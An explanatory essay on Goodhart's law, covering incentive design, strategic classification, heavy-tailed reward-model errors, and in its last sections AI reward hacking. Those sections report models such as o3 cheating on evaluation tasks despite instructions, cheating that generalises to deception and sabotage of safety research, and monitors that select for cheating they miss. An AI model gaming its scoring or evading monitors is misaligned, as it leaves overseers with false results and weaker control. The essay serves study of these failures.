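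best bonus = value of an hour on tested skills − (hours displaced × value of an hour on untested skills)

Suppose an hour on tested skills is worth 1, and each extra hour displaces half an hour on untested skills. The best bonus is 0.5 if an hour on untested skills is also worth 1, and zero if it is worth 2. If it is worth 3, each extra hour on tested skills loses half a unit of value overall, so a bonus does reduce the total value of the teaching. The formula then gives a negative bonus, which would pay teachers for low scores. If teachers can lower scores without effort, a school can't sensibly offer that, so it should pay a flat salary. By the same formula, if good teaching of basic skills made the other teaching easier, the best bonus would be higher than 1.

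Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure how quickly the builder finishes, but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. The builder is equally happy to spend an hour on speed or on quality, and a job done with no care is worthless. For a fixed fee, the builder will work a reasonable number of hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder will spend every hour on speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The switch is this sudden because the example assumes the builder has no preference between the tasks, whereas a builder with some pride in the work would ignore a small bonus.

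Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why deadline bonuses are common in commercial construction but surprisingly rare in home renovation. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can specify and check their quality. Another plausible explanation they mention is that homeowners change their plans so often that any deadline would lapse.

Their theory also offers remedies besides a smaller bonus, such as ownership. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus. Because a franchisee owns the long-term value of the business, they have a reason to maintain it even when current sales pay well. A salaried manager who got the same reward for sales but didn't own the business might let it run down.

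Another remedy is to divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another job with weak ones. A school could have some teachers teach basic skills and others teach higher-level thinking. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and a teacher who explains fractions well is probably teaching both. The pay patterns that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fit their theory, but don't show that firms have found the best arrangement.

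### Rules that allow for gaming

Admissions offices and lenders, which often base decisions on predictions, can also work out how people will respond to a rule and adjust it beforehand. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and may spend money or effort to change his data before Jury applies it.

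Their example is the number of books in a child's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. If an admissions office used this number, parents would soon buy "an attic full of unread books". Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, a place is worth $200 to every family, and a book costs $2. If the school requires 100 books, any family that owns even one will buy the rest. If it requires 200, only families that already own more than 100 will think the rest are worth buying. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, even though everyone knows the rule.

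Hardt and colleagues prove that this approach works for a broad class of costs. The class includes any case where each state has its own price no matter how a person reached it, as a collection of books does. For such costs, a fast algorithm can use examples to learn a rule whose accuracy is as close to the best possible as Jury likes. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier when spammers did even a little gaming, and it tolerated sizeable errors in the assumed costs.

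For general cost functions, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve. These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular school or bank may face an easy one.

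The higher bar is accurate, but it has drawbacks. A family with 101 books has to spend $198 on unread ones to prove something that was already true. The bar also fails if a place is worth $400 to richer families, because any of them with at least one book will buy their way in. The school could instead make gaming harder, for instance by asking applicants about the books. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes deterring it with the risk of an audit.

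In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), Hennessy and Charles Goodhart, for whom the law is named, apply a similar idea to numerical scores. They assume that a lender has unmanipulated data about past borrowers, and that future applicants will manipulate their data at a cost the lender knows.

Suppose each $1,000 of savings adds 4 points to a credit score, and overstating savings by *s* thousand dollars is as bad for an applicant as losing *s*² points. Every applicant will overstate by $2,000, because overstating by more would hurt them more than the extra points would help. Every score rises by 8 points, so the lender can subtract 8 from all of them and recover the original predictions.

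The correction is different if the cost depends on the percentage by which applicants exaggerate. People with more savings then exaggerate by more, so subtracting a constant won't work. With a comparable cost, the lender should cut the weight on savings from 4 points to 2. Applicants will respond by doubling the savings they report, so 2 points for each reported $1,000 will equal 4 points for each real $1,000. Such a correction doesn't always exist, because the equation for the new weight sometimes has no solution.

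For less tidy cases, Hennessy and Goodhart suggest a general procedure:

1. Choose a candidate set of weights.
2. Alter the honest data in the way that applicants would if they faced those weights.
3. Measure how well the weights predict real outcomes from the altered data, and keep the weights that do best.

This follows Lucas's advice to model how people respond to a policy, but it depends on knowing how hard people find it to lie. Suppose half the applicants lie easily and overstate their savings by $4,000, while the other half find it hard and overstate by $1,000. Their scores rise by 16 and 4 points. If the lender subtracts the average of 10, the first group's scores are still 6 points too high and the second group's are 6 too low. Hennessy and Goodhart acknowledge work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences between people prevent the designer from eliminating the bias.

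Even when the correction works perfectly, applicants still lie. In the first example, lying costs each applicant the equivalent of 4 points and gains them nothing, but an honest applicant would score 8 points too low. Hennessy and Goodhart call this an inefficient equilibrium. The lender could reduce the waste by putting less weight on everything applicants can manipulate, since halving the weights cuts the cost of manipulation to a quarter. But the lender doesn't bear that cost, so it will choose larger weights than a planner who counted it. Averaging the predictions of several models also reduces the waste. If two models rely on entirely different data and would each cause the same manipulation cost, their average causes half as much as either would alone.

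### Retraining until people stop reacting

An institution that doesn't know how hard it is for people to game its model can update the model whenever behaviour changes. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) show when this updating, which engineers often regard as endless, comes to an end. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

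Retraining can go on for ever. Imagine a navigation app that sends all drivers to whichever of two roads was empty yesterday. The traffic jam will switch roads every day. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The curvature γ reflects how sharply the error rises as a model departs from the best fit, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes with the model or the data. The replacements for any two models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the models themselves. If that factor is a half, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model, leaving less than a thousandth of it after ten rounds.

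The proof also requires that γ is above zero and β is finite. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A designer can increase γ by penalizing large weights, which also reduces gaming in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining settle in a wider range of problems.

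Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation based on the credit records of 18,357 people. Simulated applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. The model settled within a few rounds of retraining when applicants could alter these features slightly, but not when they could alter them a lot. Of the response strengths tested, the theorem's guarantee covered only the weakest, ε = 0.01. The borrower data were real, but the researchers programmed the gaming, so the experiment does not show how strongly real applicants react.

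Of all the available models, a stable model has the lowest prediction error on the data that its own use produces. This is an achievement, but it doesn't guarantee that the model serves any goal other than accurate prediction. A variation on one of the examples in *Performative Prediction* shows why.

Suppose a school forecasts exam results for two groups of equal size. Without forecasts, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would pass. But teachers give more attention to pupils with good forecasts, so for every 5 points a group's forecast is above or below 50%, its pass rate rises or falls by 1 point. If the school forecasts 70% and 30%, the results will be 74% and 26%. It retrains on those results, and after a few rounds the forecasts settle at 75% and 25%. The forecasts are now exactly right, but the gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to 50, and the school will never learn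 from further retraining that its forecasts caused the increase.

Minimizing the error would make things worse. The forecasts with the lowest average squared error are 83% and 17%. They exaggerate the gap between the groups, since the actual results would be about 77% and 23%, but they also widen it, which makes each pupil's result easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models and those with the lowest possible error are close together when people respond weakly to predictions and the error is sharply curved. But this shouldn't reassure a school that wants to help the weaker group, because prediction error doesn't include that goal.

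Stability still helps an institution that checks the goal separately. Early results can be misleading while people are adjusting to a new rule, as they were for the government in Lucas's example of inflation and output. Once behaviour has settled, the school can compare pass rates with those from before the forecasts began and decide whether to keep the forecasts.

### Practical rules for better metrics

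Most managers don't know how hard it is for their staff to game a measure, or how closely that measure aligns with their goal. Manheim offers rules that don't require this knowledge. Each rule helps with only some of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and each has a drawback.

| Rule | What it counters | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Use several measures | Neglect of whatever a single measure omits, and chance errors in any one of them | Complexity, and more measures to protect from gaming |
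| Keep the measure secret | Adversarial failure, because people can't target what they don't know | Transparency and trust |
| Randomise the measures or their weights | Adversarial failure, because gaming any one measure pays off less often | Perceived fairness, and a looser fit with the goal |
| Choose among the measures afterwards | Adversarial failure, because evaluators can discard a measure that people have gamed | Slow feedback, and discretion that evaluators can abuse |
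| Review the metric at set dates | Causal failure, as behaviour adjusts to the metric | Time and money for monitoring |
| Set a standard instead of rewarding the maximum | Extremal failure | Little reason to do better than the standard |

Using several measures helps most when they have different weaknesses. If pupils are tested only in reading and arithmetic, their school gets no credit for teaching science, art or sport. Even a rough measure of time spent on art gives the school a reason to keep teaching it. But testing pupils in more subjects takes up more teaching time and doesn't stop a teacher from leaking the answers.

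Secrecy works best for a measure that people will meet only once, such as a set of exam questions. People still need to understand the goal, since pupils who don't know the subject of an exam can't prepare for it. Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. The law also requires some public bodies to be open about their rules.

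Randomisation can be very effective when full measurement is too expensive. Suppose the bus company can afford to check only one of the mechanic's two tasks. If it always checks repairs, the best net value is 0.5. It could instead toss a coin after the work is finished and pay 2 per unit for whichever task comes up. Each task then pays 1 per unit on average, so the mechanic does one unit of both and the net value reaches its ideal of 1. The mechanic earns the same whichever way the coin lands, and takes a risk only by neglecting one task. But the company must be able to measure either task, so randomisation can't help with work that nobody knows how to measure.

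Choosing the measures afterwards has a similar deterrent effect, but people may suspect that the evaluators picked measures that suit their favourites. Manheim proposes publishing a list of possible measures and the selection process in advance, then having an uninvolved third party decide which measures to drop or give less weight.

Standards can create targets of their own. Manheim gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to log these hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, and some crews may now be more overworked than before.

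Manheim supports his rules with arguments and examples, not trials, so his work doesn't show how much gaming each rule would prevent. He also recommends imagining how people might game a metric before introducing it, and dropping the metric if the distortion would outweigh the benefit. Institutions can often keep the measurement and remove the reward. For example, a company might use sales figures to find people who could coach their colleagues, rather than to decide bonuses. It can be hard to keep measurement and reward separate. Researchers developed a phonics check for six-year-olds in British schools to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, but officials soon used the results to judge teachers and schools. An institution that wants to keep a measure free of rewards therefore also needs a rule about who may use it and for what.

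## Does optimising a proxy harder always end in harm?

Optimising a proxy harder does not always end in harm. The result depends largely on where the highest scores come from. Suppose a foundation receives a million applications a year and funds the projects with the highest estimated benefit. True benefits follow a bell curve and the estimates are accurate, except that a software fault adds a random, enormous amount to one estimate in 10,000. If the foundation funds the top 1%, only about one winner in a hundred is chosen because of the fault, and the average winner is 2.6 standard deviations better than the average applicant. If it funds the top 0.1%, that figure rises to 3.1, although the fault accounts for a tenth of the winners. If it funds only the top 0.01%, practically every winner is chosen because of the fault, and the average winner is no better than the average applicant.

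Mathematicians who study Goodhart's law often use a model of this kind:

M = G + error

M is the proxy and G is the goal. As in Manheim and Garrabrant's account, optimising harder means keeping only the cases above a higher threshold, *m*. The question is how the average value of G among the remaining cases changes as *m* rises. Maier and colleagues rely on results from this model to argue for a limit on optimisation.

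### When errors follow a bell curve

Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the goal and an error, which are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, with a variance of 4 for the goal and 1 for the error. The most likely way to reach an extremely high score, such as 10, is with 8 from the goal and 2 from the error. Reaching it through error alone would take an error 10 standard deviations above average, which is about e⁴⁰ times less likely. Raising the threshold therefore selects for more of both the goal and the error.

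Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that when only cases with a proxy score above *m* are kept, their average goal value grows as roughly 0.8*m*, where 0.8 is the goal's share of the total variance. They also prove that the correlation between proxy and goal among these cases falls as about 4.5/*m*. The correlation is 0.89 before any selection, 0.37 among cases that score above 10, and less than 0.05 among those above 100.

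A weak correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring cases is poor evidence that optimisation has failed. Most cases that score above 10 on the proxy score only just above it, and such small differences are little help in telling which case is best. But the average goal value of these cases is about 8.4, compared with zero for all cases. Choosing at random from all cases instead of using the proxy would lose that entire gain.

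Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula also covers errors that are related to the goal. If the variances of goal and error are *a* and *b* and their covariance is *c*, then for high thresholds

average goal ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

In the example, a covariance of 1 lowers the multiplier from 0.8 to 0.71. A covariance of −1, which means the proxy tends to underrate good cases, raises it to 1. The top of the fraction, *a* + *c*, is the covariance between the proxy and the goal. So with bell curves, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful, however hard anyone optimises it.

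### When extreme errors are common

Extreme errors are much more common when errors are heavy-tailed than when they follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, an error of 11 standard deviations is tens of thousands of times rarer than one of 10. If the chance of an error above *x* is instead 1/*x*³, an error above 11 is only about a quarter rarer than one above 10. Very high scores then come mostly from error, because a huge error is much easier to find than a huge value of the goal.

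El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a case where the goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. In their simulation, the chance of an error above *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^2.5. To score above 10, the best possible candidate needs an error above 9 and the worst needs one above 10, so the best is about 30% more likely to pass. At a threshold of 100, the errors needed are 99 and 100, and the advantage shrinks to 2.5%. As the threshold rises, the average goal among those selected rises at first, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5, the average with no selection.

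Past the peak, the worst candidates who pass the threshold score higher on the proxy, on average, than the best. With this power law, errors above any high cutoff average 1.67 times that cutoff, so the worst candidates who pass a threshold of 10 score 16.7 on average, while the best score 16.

Exponential errors are the borderline case. The best candidate's advantage is the same at every high threshold, so raising the threshold further neither helps nor harms the goal.

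How a proxy's errors are distributed matters far more than its overall accuracy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise picking no fewer than the top 14% when the correlation is 0.99, but this advice applies to power-law errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, it can be reasonable to pick only the top one in 50 billion using the same proxy.

The goal can have a heavy tail too: some projects might really be thousands of times better than the typical one. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the highest scores mostly reflect real value, and the proxy becomes more reliable under hard selection. A heavy-tailed goal can delay the damage even when the error's tail is heavier. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations, where the goal and the error both follow power laws, the decline started only when selection reached about one in 4 million.

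Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general versions of these results for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal value eventually returns to what it would be without selection as selection gets stronger. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value grows without limit.

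They call the first outcome "catastrophic", but it means only that all the benefit of optimising has disappeared. As long as the error is independent of the goal, selection can't leave the average goal lower than it was at the start, because a better case is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear the threshold. Other papers use different labels for the same outcomes:

| As selection gets harder, the goal... | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Kwa and colleagues | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
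|---|---|---|---|
| keeps rising while its correlation with the proxy fades | Weak | Not catastrophic | Benign |
| levels off above its starting level but below its maximum | Weak | Not catastrophic | Weak |
| rises, then falls back to its starting level | Strong | Catastrophic | Weak |
| falls to its lowest possible value | Strong | Impossible with independent errors | Strong |

The same result can therefore be called "strong", "catastrophic" or "weak" depending on the paper. Only the last row describes the kind of disaster people usually fear from a powerful AI system with the wrong objective.

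### Why a KL penalty can fail

Kwa and colleagues also prove that developers can't rely on the usual KL penalty if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than *x* is 1/*x*³. A chatbot could behave as before 99% of the time and, the other 1%, give answers that the reward model overrates by more than 1,000. Its average score would rise by at least 10, but its answers would be no better. The KL penalty would barely rise, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much likelier these answers have become, multiplied by how often the chatbot gives them. With even more overrated answers, the chatbot could get the same gain by giving them less often, and the penalty would be even lower.

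In each row of the next table, the average score rises by at least 10. The last column shows what the same trick would require if the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers overrated by more than | Share of answers | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail | KL, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 5 million |

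The χ² column shows why *Correlated Proxies* recommends that measure instead.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. A model learns from answers it has produced, and it may never produce one a billion times rarer than usual. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence will both grow during training, which might still improve the goal. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence fixed. Once the average score is large, a model trained this way can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers, which may get worse as a result.

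Training also differs from keeping every answer that scores above a threshold. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that answers scored below the model's initial average generally don't become more common, so errors in those scores usually do no harm. A reward model could give many poor answers the wrong scores without harming the chatbot's training, as long as those scores stay below that average.

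Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the failure directly in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model's scores and used a stronger reward model to represent the goal. To make the tails heavy, they raised the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's ratings rose and then collapsed, while the proxy score generally kept rising.

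They then replaced KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalises large increases in probability more heavily as its order rises. KL is the mildest case here, and order 2 is the logarithm of 1 + χ². With orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's ratings typically rose and then levelled off. Their theorem guarantees only that the proxy score can't inflate without limit, so the evidence that the goal benefits comes from the experiments. The researchers also created the heavy tails deliberately, so the experiments test the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs.

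### When the error depends on the goal

The assumption that errors are independent of the goal is convenient but often implausible. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier essay on the same model, acknowledges this. An ambitious plan can do more good or harm than a modest one and is harder to evaluate, so its value and the error in its rating both vary more. Critics of the model add that a proxy typically works only in familiar situations. An expert's rating of a research proposal may be a good guide when people write proposals to inform. If a system searches for whatever text gets the highest rating, it may find text that manipulates the expert, and the resulting error would not be random.

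When the error depends on the goal, even light tails don't guarantee that harder selection will keep improving the goal. Kwa and colleagues describe a goal that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Cases within one standard deviation of the average get an error with a standard deviation of 2, while all the others are measured perfectly. Only about one case in a billion is good enough to score above 6 without error, but roughly one in a thousand is ordinary and gets there by luck, so selecting the highest scores yields mostly ordinary cases. As the threshold rises, the average goal among the selected cases approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the ordinary cases need the least luck. Their conclusion that the goal stops improving still holds.

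Strangely, a *less* accurate proxy would do better here. If the same large error applied to every case, the average goal would grow as 0.2*m*, without limit. Because the exceptional cases are measured perfectly, they lack the lucky errors they would need to match the highest proxy scores of the other cases.

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a more harmful example. The goal is always positive and averages 1, and the error tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero. Selecting for a high score therefore selects for large errors and goal values near zero. As selection gets stricter, the average goal falls towards zero, whereas it would return to 1 if errors this heavy-tailed were independent of the goal.

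They also find that the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. For a threshold of 100, the average goal is about one ten-thousandth if the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*², and about one hundred-millionth if the chance is 1/*x*⁴. With the lighter tail, an error of 100 is very unlikely unless the goal is extremely small.

But a score of 100 is also ten thousand times rarer with the lighter tail, so reaching it takes much more selection. If the optimiser instead keeps the top one in 100 million, the average goal is about one hundred-millionth with either tail. So the example is better evidence that the relationship between goal and error matters than that light tails are dangerous.

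A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how such a relationship could arise in practice. An algorithm recommends content to a user, whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy predicts the user's satisfaction but gives ten times too much weight to their original taste, and so underestimates the drift. Over a wide range of algorithms, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. Yet out of 100,000 algorithms, the one with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal, while the best algorithm scores 56,539. They don't present this toy model as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that the algorithm with the highest proxy score can do very badly on the goal even when the two are well correlated.

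### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), then used Starling to score 16,000 shorter chatbot-generated texts. To judge the tails of the score distributions, they compared the sorted scores with those expected from a bell curve or an exponential distribution. They also used the Hill estimator, which measures how slowly the largest values thin out.

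Most of the results suggested light tails. Pythia's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for chatbot text both looked roughly like bell curves. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Using the best result from an automated search for overrated text in 1% of answers would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

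This is somewhat reassuring about two models. But a sample of 16,000 texts reveals little about an answer that occurs once in a billion, and further training might make that answer common. The researchers also measured the tail of the score, whereas the theorems concern the tail of the error. They argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since another heavy tail would have to cancel out a heavy-tailed error to hide it.

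More recent findings are mostly consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but found that training a model to exploit a reward model's weaknesses can produce heavier tails. A reward model that appears safe in ordinary use may therefore be unsafe when a model is optimised to exploit its errors.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the score distribution separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. They use "heavy" differently from the earlier measurements, so the findings don't conflict. Their scores have a maximum, and a heavy tail means that many responses score near it. Their method selects aggressively on prompts with light tails and cautiously on those with heavy ones. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice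 questions and general instructions, it generally avoided the decline that came with keeping the top-scoring response from ever larger samples. They warn that their estimates can be very noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

Noise may be a problem even with thousands. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how toxic the outputs of four language models were, using an index that is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. Three mistakes could each have produced a publishable but false result:

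- With 2,000 prompts, disturbing one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.
- The index came out between 0.9 and 1.2, which is very heavy. But the toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1 and piled up near the top. After Zhou converted them to a scale without limits, the index was close to zero or slightly negative.
- At one of five possible cut-offs for what counts as the tail, two models appeared to differ. The difference did not hold up at neighbouring cut-offs.

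Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index takes at least 31,400 prompts per model, and a difference of 0.05 takes 125,600. The measurements were of toxicity, not errors in reward models, so they don't show that Kwa and colleagues were wrong. Kwa and colleagues' scores also had no upper limit, which rules out the problem with the scale. But a developer who wants to rely on light tails will need large samples and several checks.

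### Whether light tails or bounded scores are enough

A developer who isn't sure how heavy the tails are could cap the scores. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome, since no single answer can then raise the average much. Capping has worked well enough for Atari games, where researchers commonly limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. It works less well when extreme outcomes matter. A trading system with capped rewards could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

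Capping scores also can't correct a reward model that ranks bad answers highest. If a developer squeezes every score into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order, best-of-*n* sampling will pick the same answers as before, including any that the reward model badly overrates. The powers that Zhang and colleagues applied would have made no difference to best-of-*n* either. Rescaling does, however, change how strongly training pushes towards extreme scores.

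Better evaluation might help. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested averaging many independent ratings to tame heavy-tailed errors. If the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³ for large *x*, a single rating has a one in 1,000 chance of an error above 10. Averaging ten ratings cuts that chance to about one in 100,000. Taking the median of three would cut it to about three in a million, because two of the three ratings would need errors that large. The reader doubted, however, that independent ratings are achievable.

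El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the heavy tail may belong to the goal itself. Suppose a reward model's scores run from 0 to 10, but one possible action would cause a disaster worth −1,000,000. If that action scores 10, the error is 1,000,010, almost all of it because the disaster is so bad. Yet the scores are bounded, and a sample of them would look harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think the goal's worst tail might largely determine how harmful optimisation is, and nobody can estimate that tail from proxy scores alone. They call this argument speculative, because in this case the goal and the error are unlikely to be independent and most of their theorems don't apply.

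The best-known experimental evidence also suggests that tails are only part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues found that performance on the goal declined as they optimised against reward models. In theory, this shouldn't have happened if the models' errors were light-tailed and independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors depended on the goal, because answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes tend to have features that people dislike. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

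A heavy tail is therefore a good reason to optimise less or to replace the KL penalty, but a light tail is not enough to show that optimising harder is safe. A more direct test is to take the highest-scoring outputs at each level of optimisation and judge how good they are. The foundation would discover its software fault by reading a few dozen of the winning applications. A developer can check a chatbot's answers the same way, if the reviewers can tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

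## Do corrections keep pace with more capable AI?

As models improve, their highest-scoring outputs become harder to check. Most of the evidence on whether corrections are keeping up comes from tests that count cases of *reward hacking* (testers usually call it "cheating"), where a system scores well in a way its designers did not want.

### Telling a model not to cheat

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published some of the first detailed figures in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The report is mainly about o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, which implies at least 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

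METR suggests several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench the model could see all the code that would score its work, which made the scoring easier to bypass and may have prompted it to cheat. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software. Testers can hide scoring code, but if the difficulty of the tasks caused the cheating, it will return whenever developers give models harder work.

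Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the problem, because when METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its conduct was what the user wanted. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, reproduces the resulting rates, which work out as follows.

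| Instruction added to the task | Runs where o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

Luck could easily produce a difference of two or three runs in 20, so these figures don't show that any of the instructions helped, or that one of them backfired. But if an instruction had nearly eliminated the cheating, that would have been obvious.

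This casts doubt on the hope that AI systems will become safer as they get better at learning what people want. On that task, o3 could already say what the user wanted, but its training had not made it act on that knowledge. The people who attempted METR's tasks for comparison had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. However, people had easier ways to cheat, and a few used them.

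METR's counts of cheating are probably too low. On runs from an earlier Claude model, METR looked for cheating both by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model review the transcripts. The first method found three real cases and the second found four, but only two cases were found by both. If the methods miss cases independently, the likely total is about six (3 × 4 / 2), one more than the five they found between them. The numbers are tiny, but each method missed cases that the other found.

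*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known opportunities to cheat into coding tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when a model takes one. The prompts vary in how much they reveal about the opportunity, so researchers can test whether an instruction also prevents cheating that its writer did not foresee. This matters more than whether it prevents cheating the writer could describe.

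### How training reinforces a mistake

OpenAI traced a strange but harmless habit in ChatGPT to a reward model. Rogero recounts that the company built the reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona and give ChatGPT more personality. Answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures happened to score higher than similar answers that didn't. Models trained with these scores began to mention such creatures more often. OpenAI used some of their answers to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up with the same habit.

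A small bias can have a large effect in such a loop. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions goblins, and each round of training raises the odds of a mention by half. After ten rounds the odds are 58 times as high, and about one answer in 18 mentions goblins.

The goblins were easy for OpenAI to notice. If a reward model slightly favoured answers that sounded confident, the same process could make every later model sound too confident, and users would be much slower to notice. The episode shows that developers can find the cause of a fault in training once they have seen the symptom, but it is less reassuring about faults with no obvious symptom.

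Cheating can spread through training in a similar way, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including cheating. Rogero cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training also became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

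METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor detects cheating may favour cheating that the monitor misses. In that case, the monitor becomes another proxy. Suppose 1,000 training runs include 100 with blatant cheating and 10 with subtle cheating, and the monitor catches 95% of the blatant cases but only 20% of the subtle ones. Training would still reward 5 blatant cases and 8 subtle ones, so most of the rewarded cheating would be subtle, even though blatant cheating was ten times as common at the start.

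METR prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then repair them. Repairing a flaw removes the reward for exploiting it, even in cases the monitor would have missed. According to Rogero, researchers generally agree that tests with fewer loopholes lead to less cheating. But closing every loophole is rarely feasible, and more capable models can find more of them.

Anthropic's researchers also had some success with *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so training doesn't teach it to disobey. This prevented the wider misbehaviour better than training on human feedback did. However, nobody understands very well why it works, and later tests have found gaps. The researchers recommend it as one safeguard among several.

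### Cheating rates in late 2026

Some of the newest models cheat very rarely, at least on one set of tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a ranking of 20 models by how often they cheat while carrying out ordinary tasks as agents. The score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. These are some of the results:

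| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

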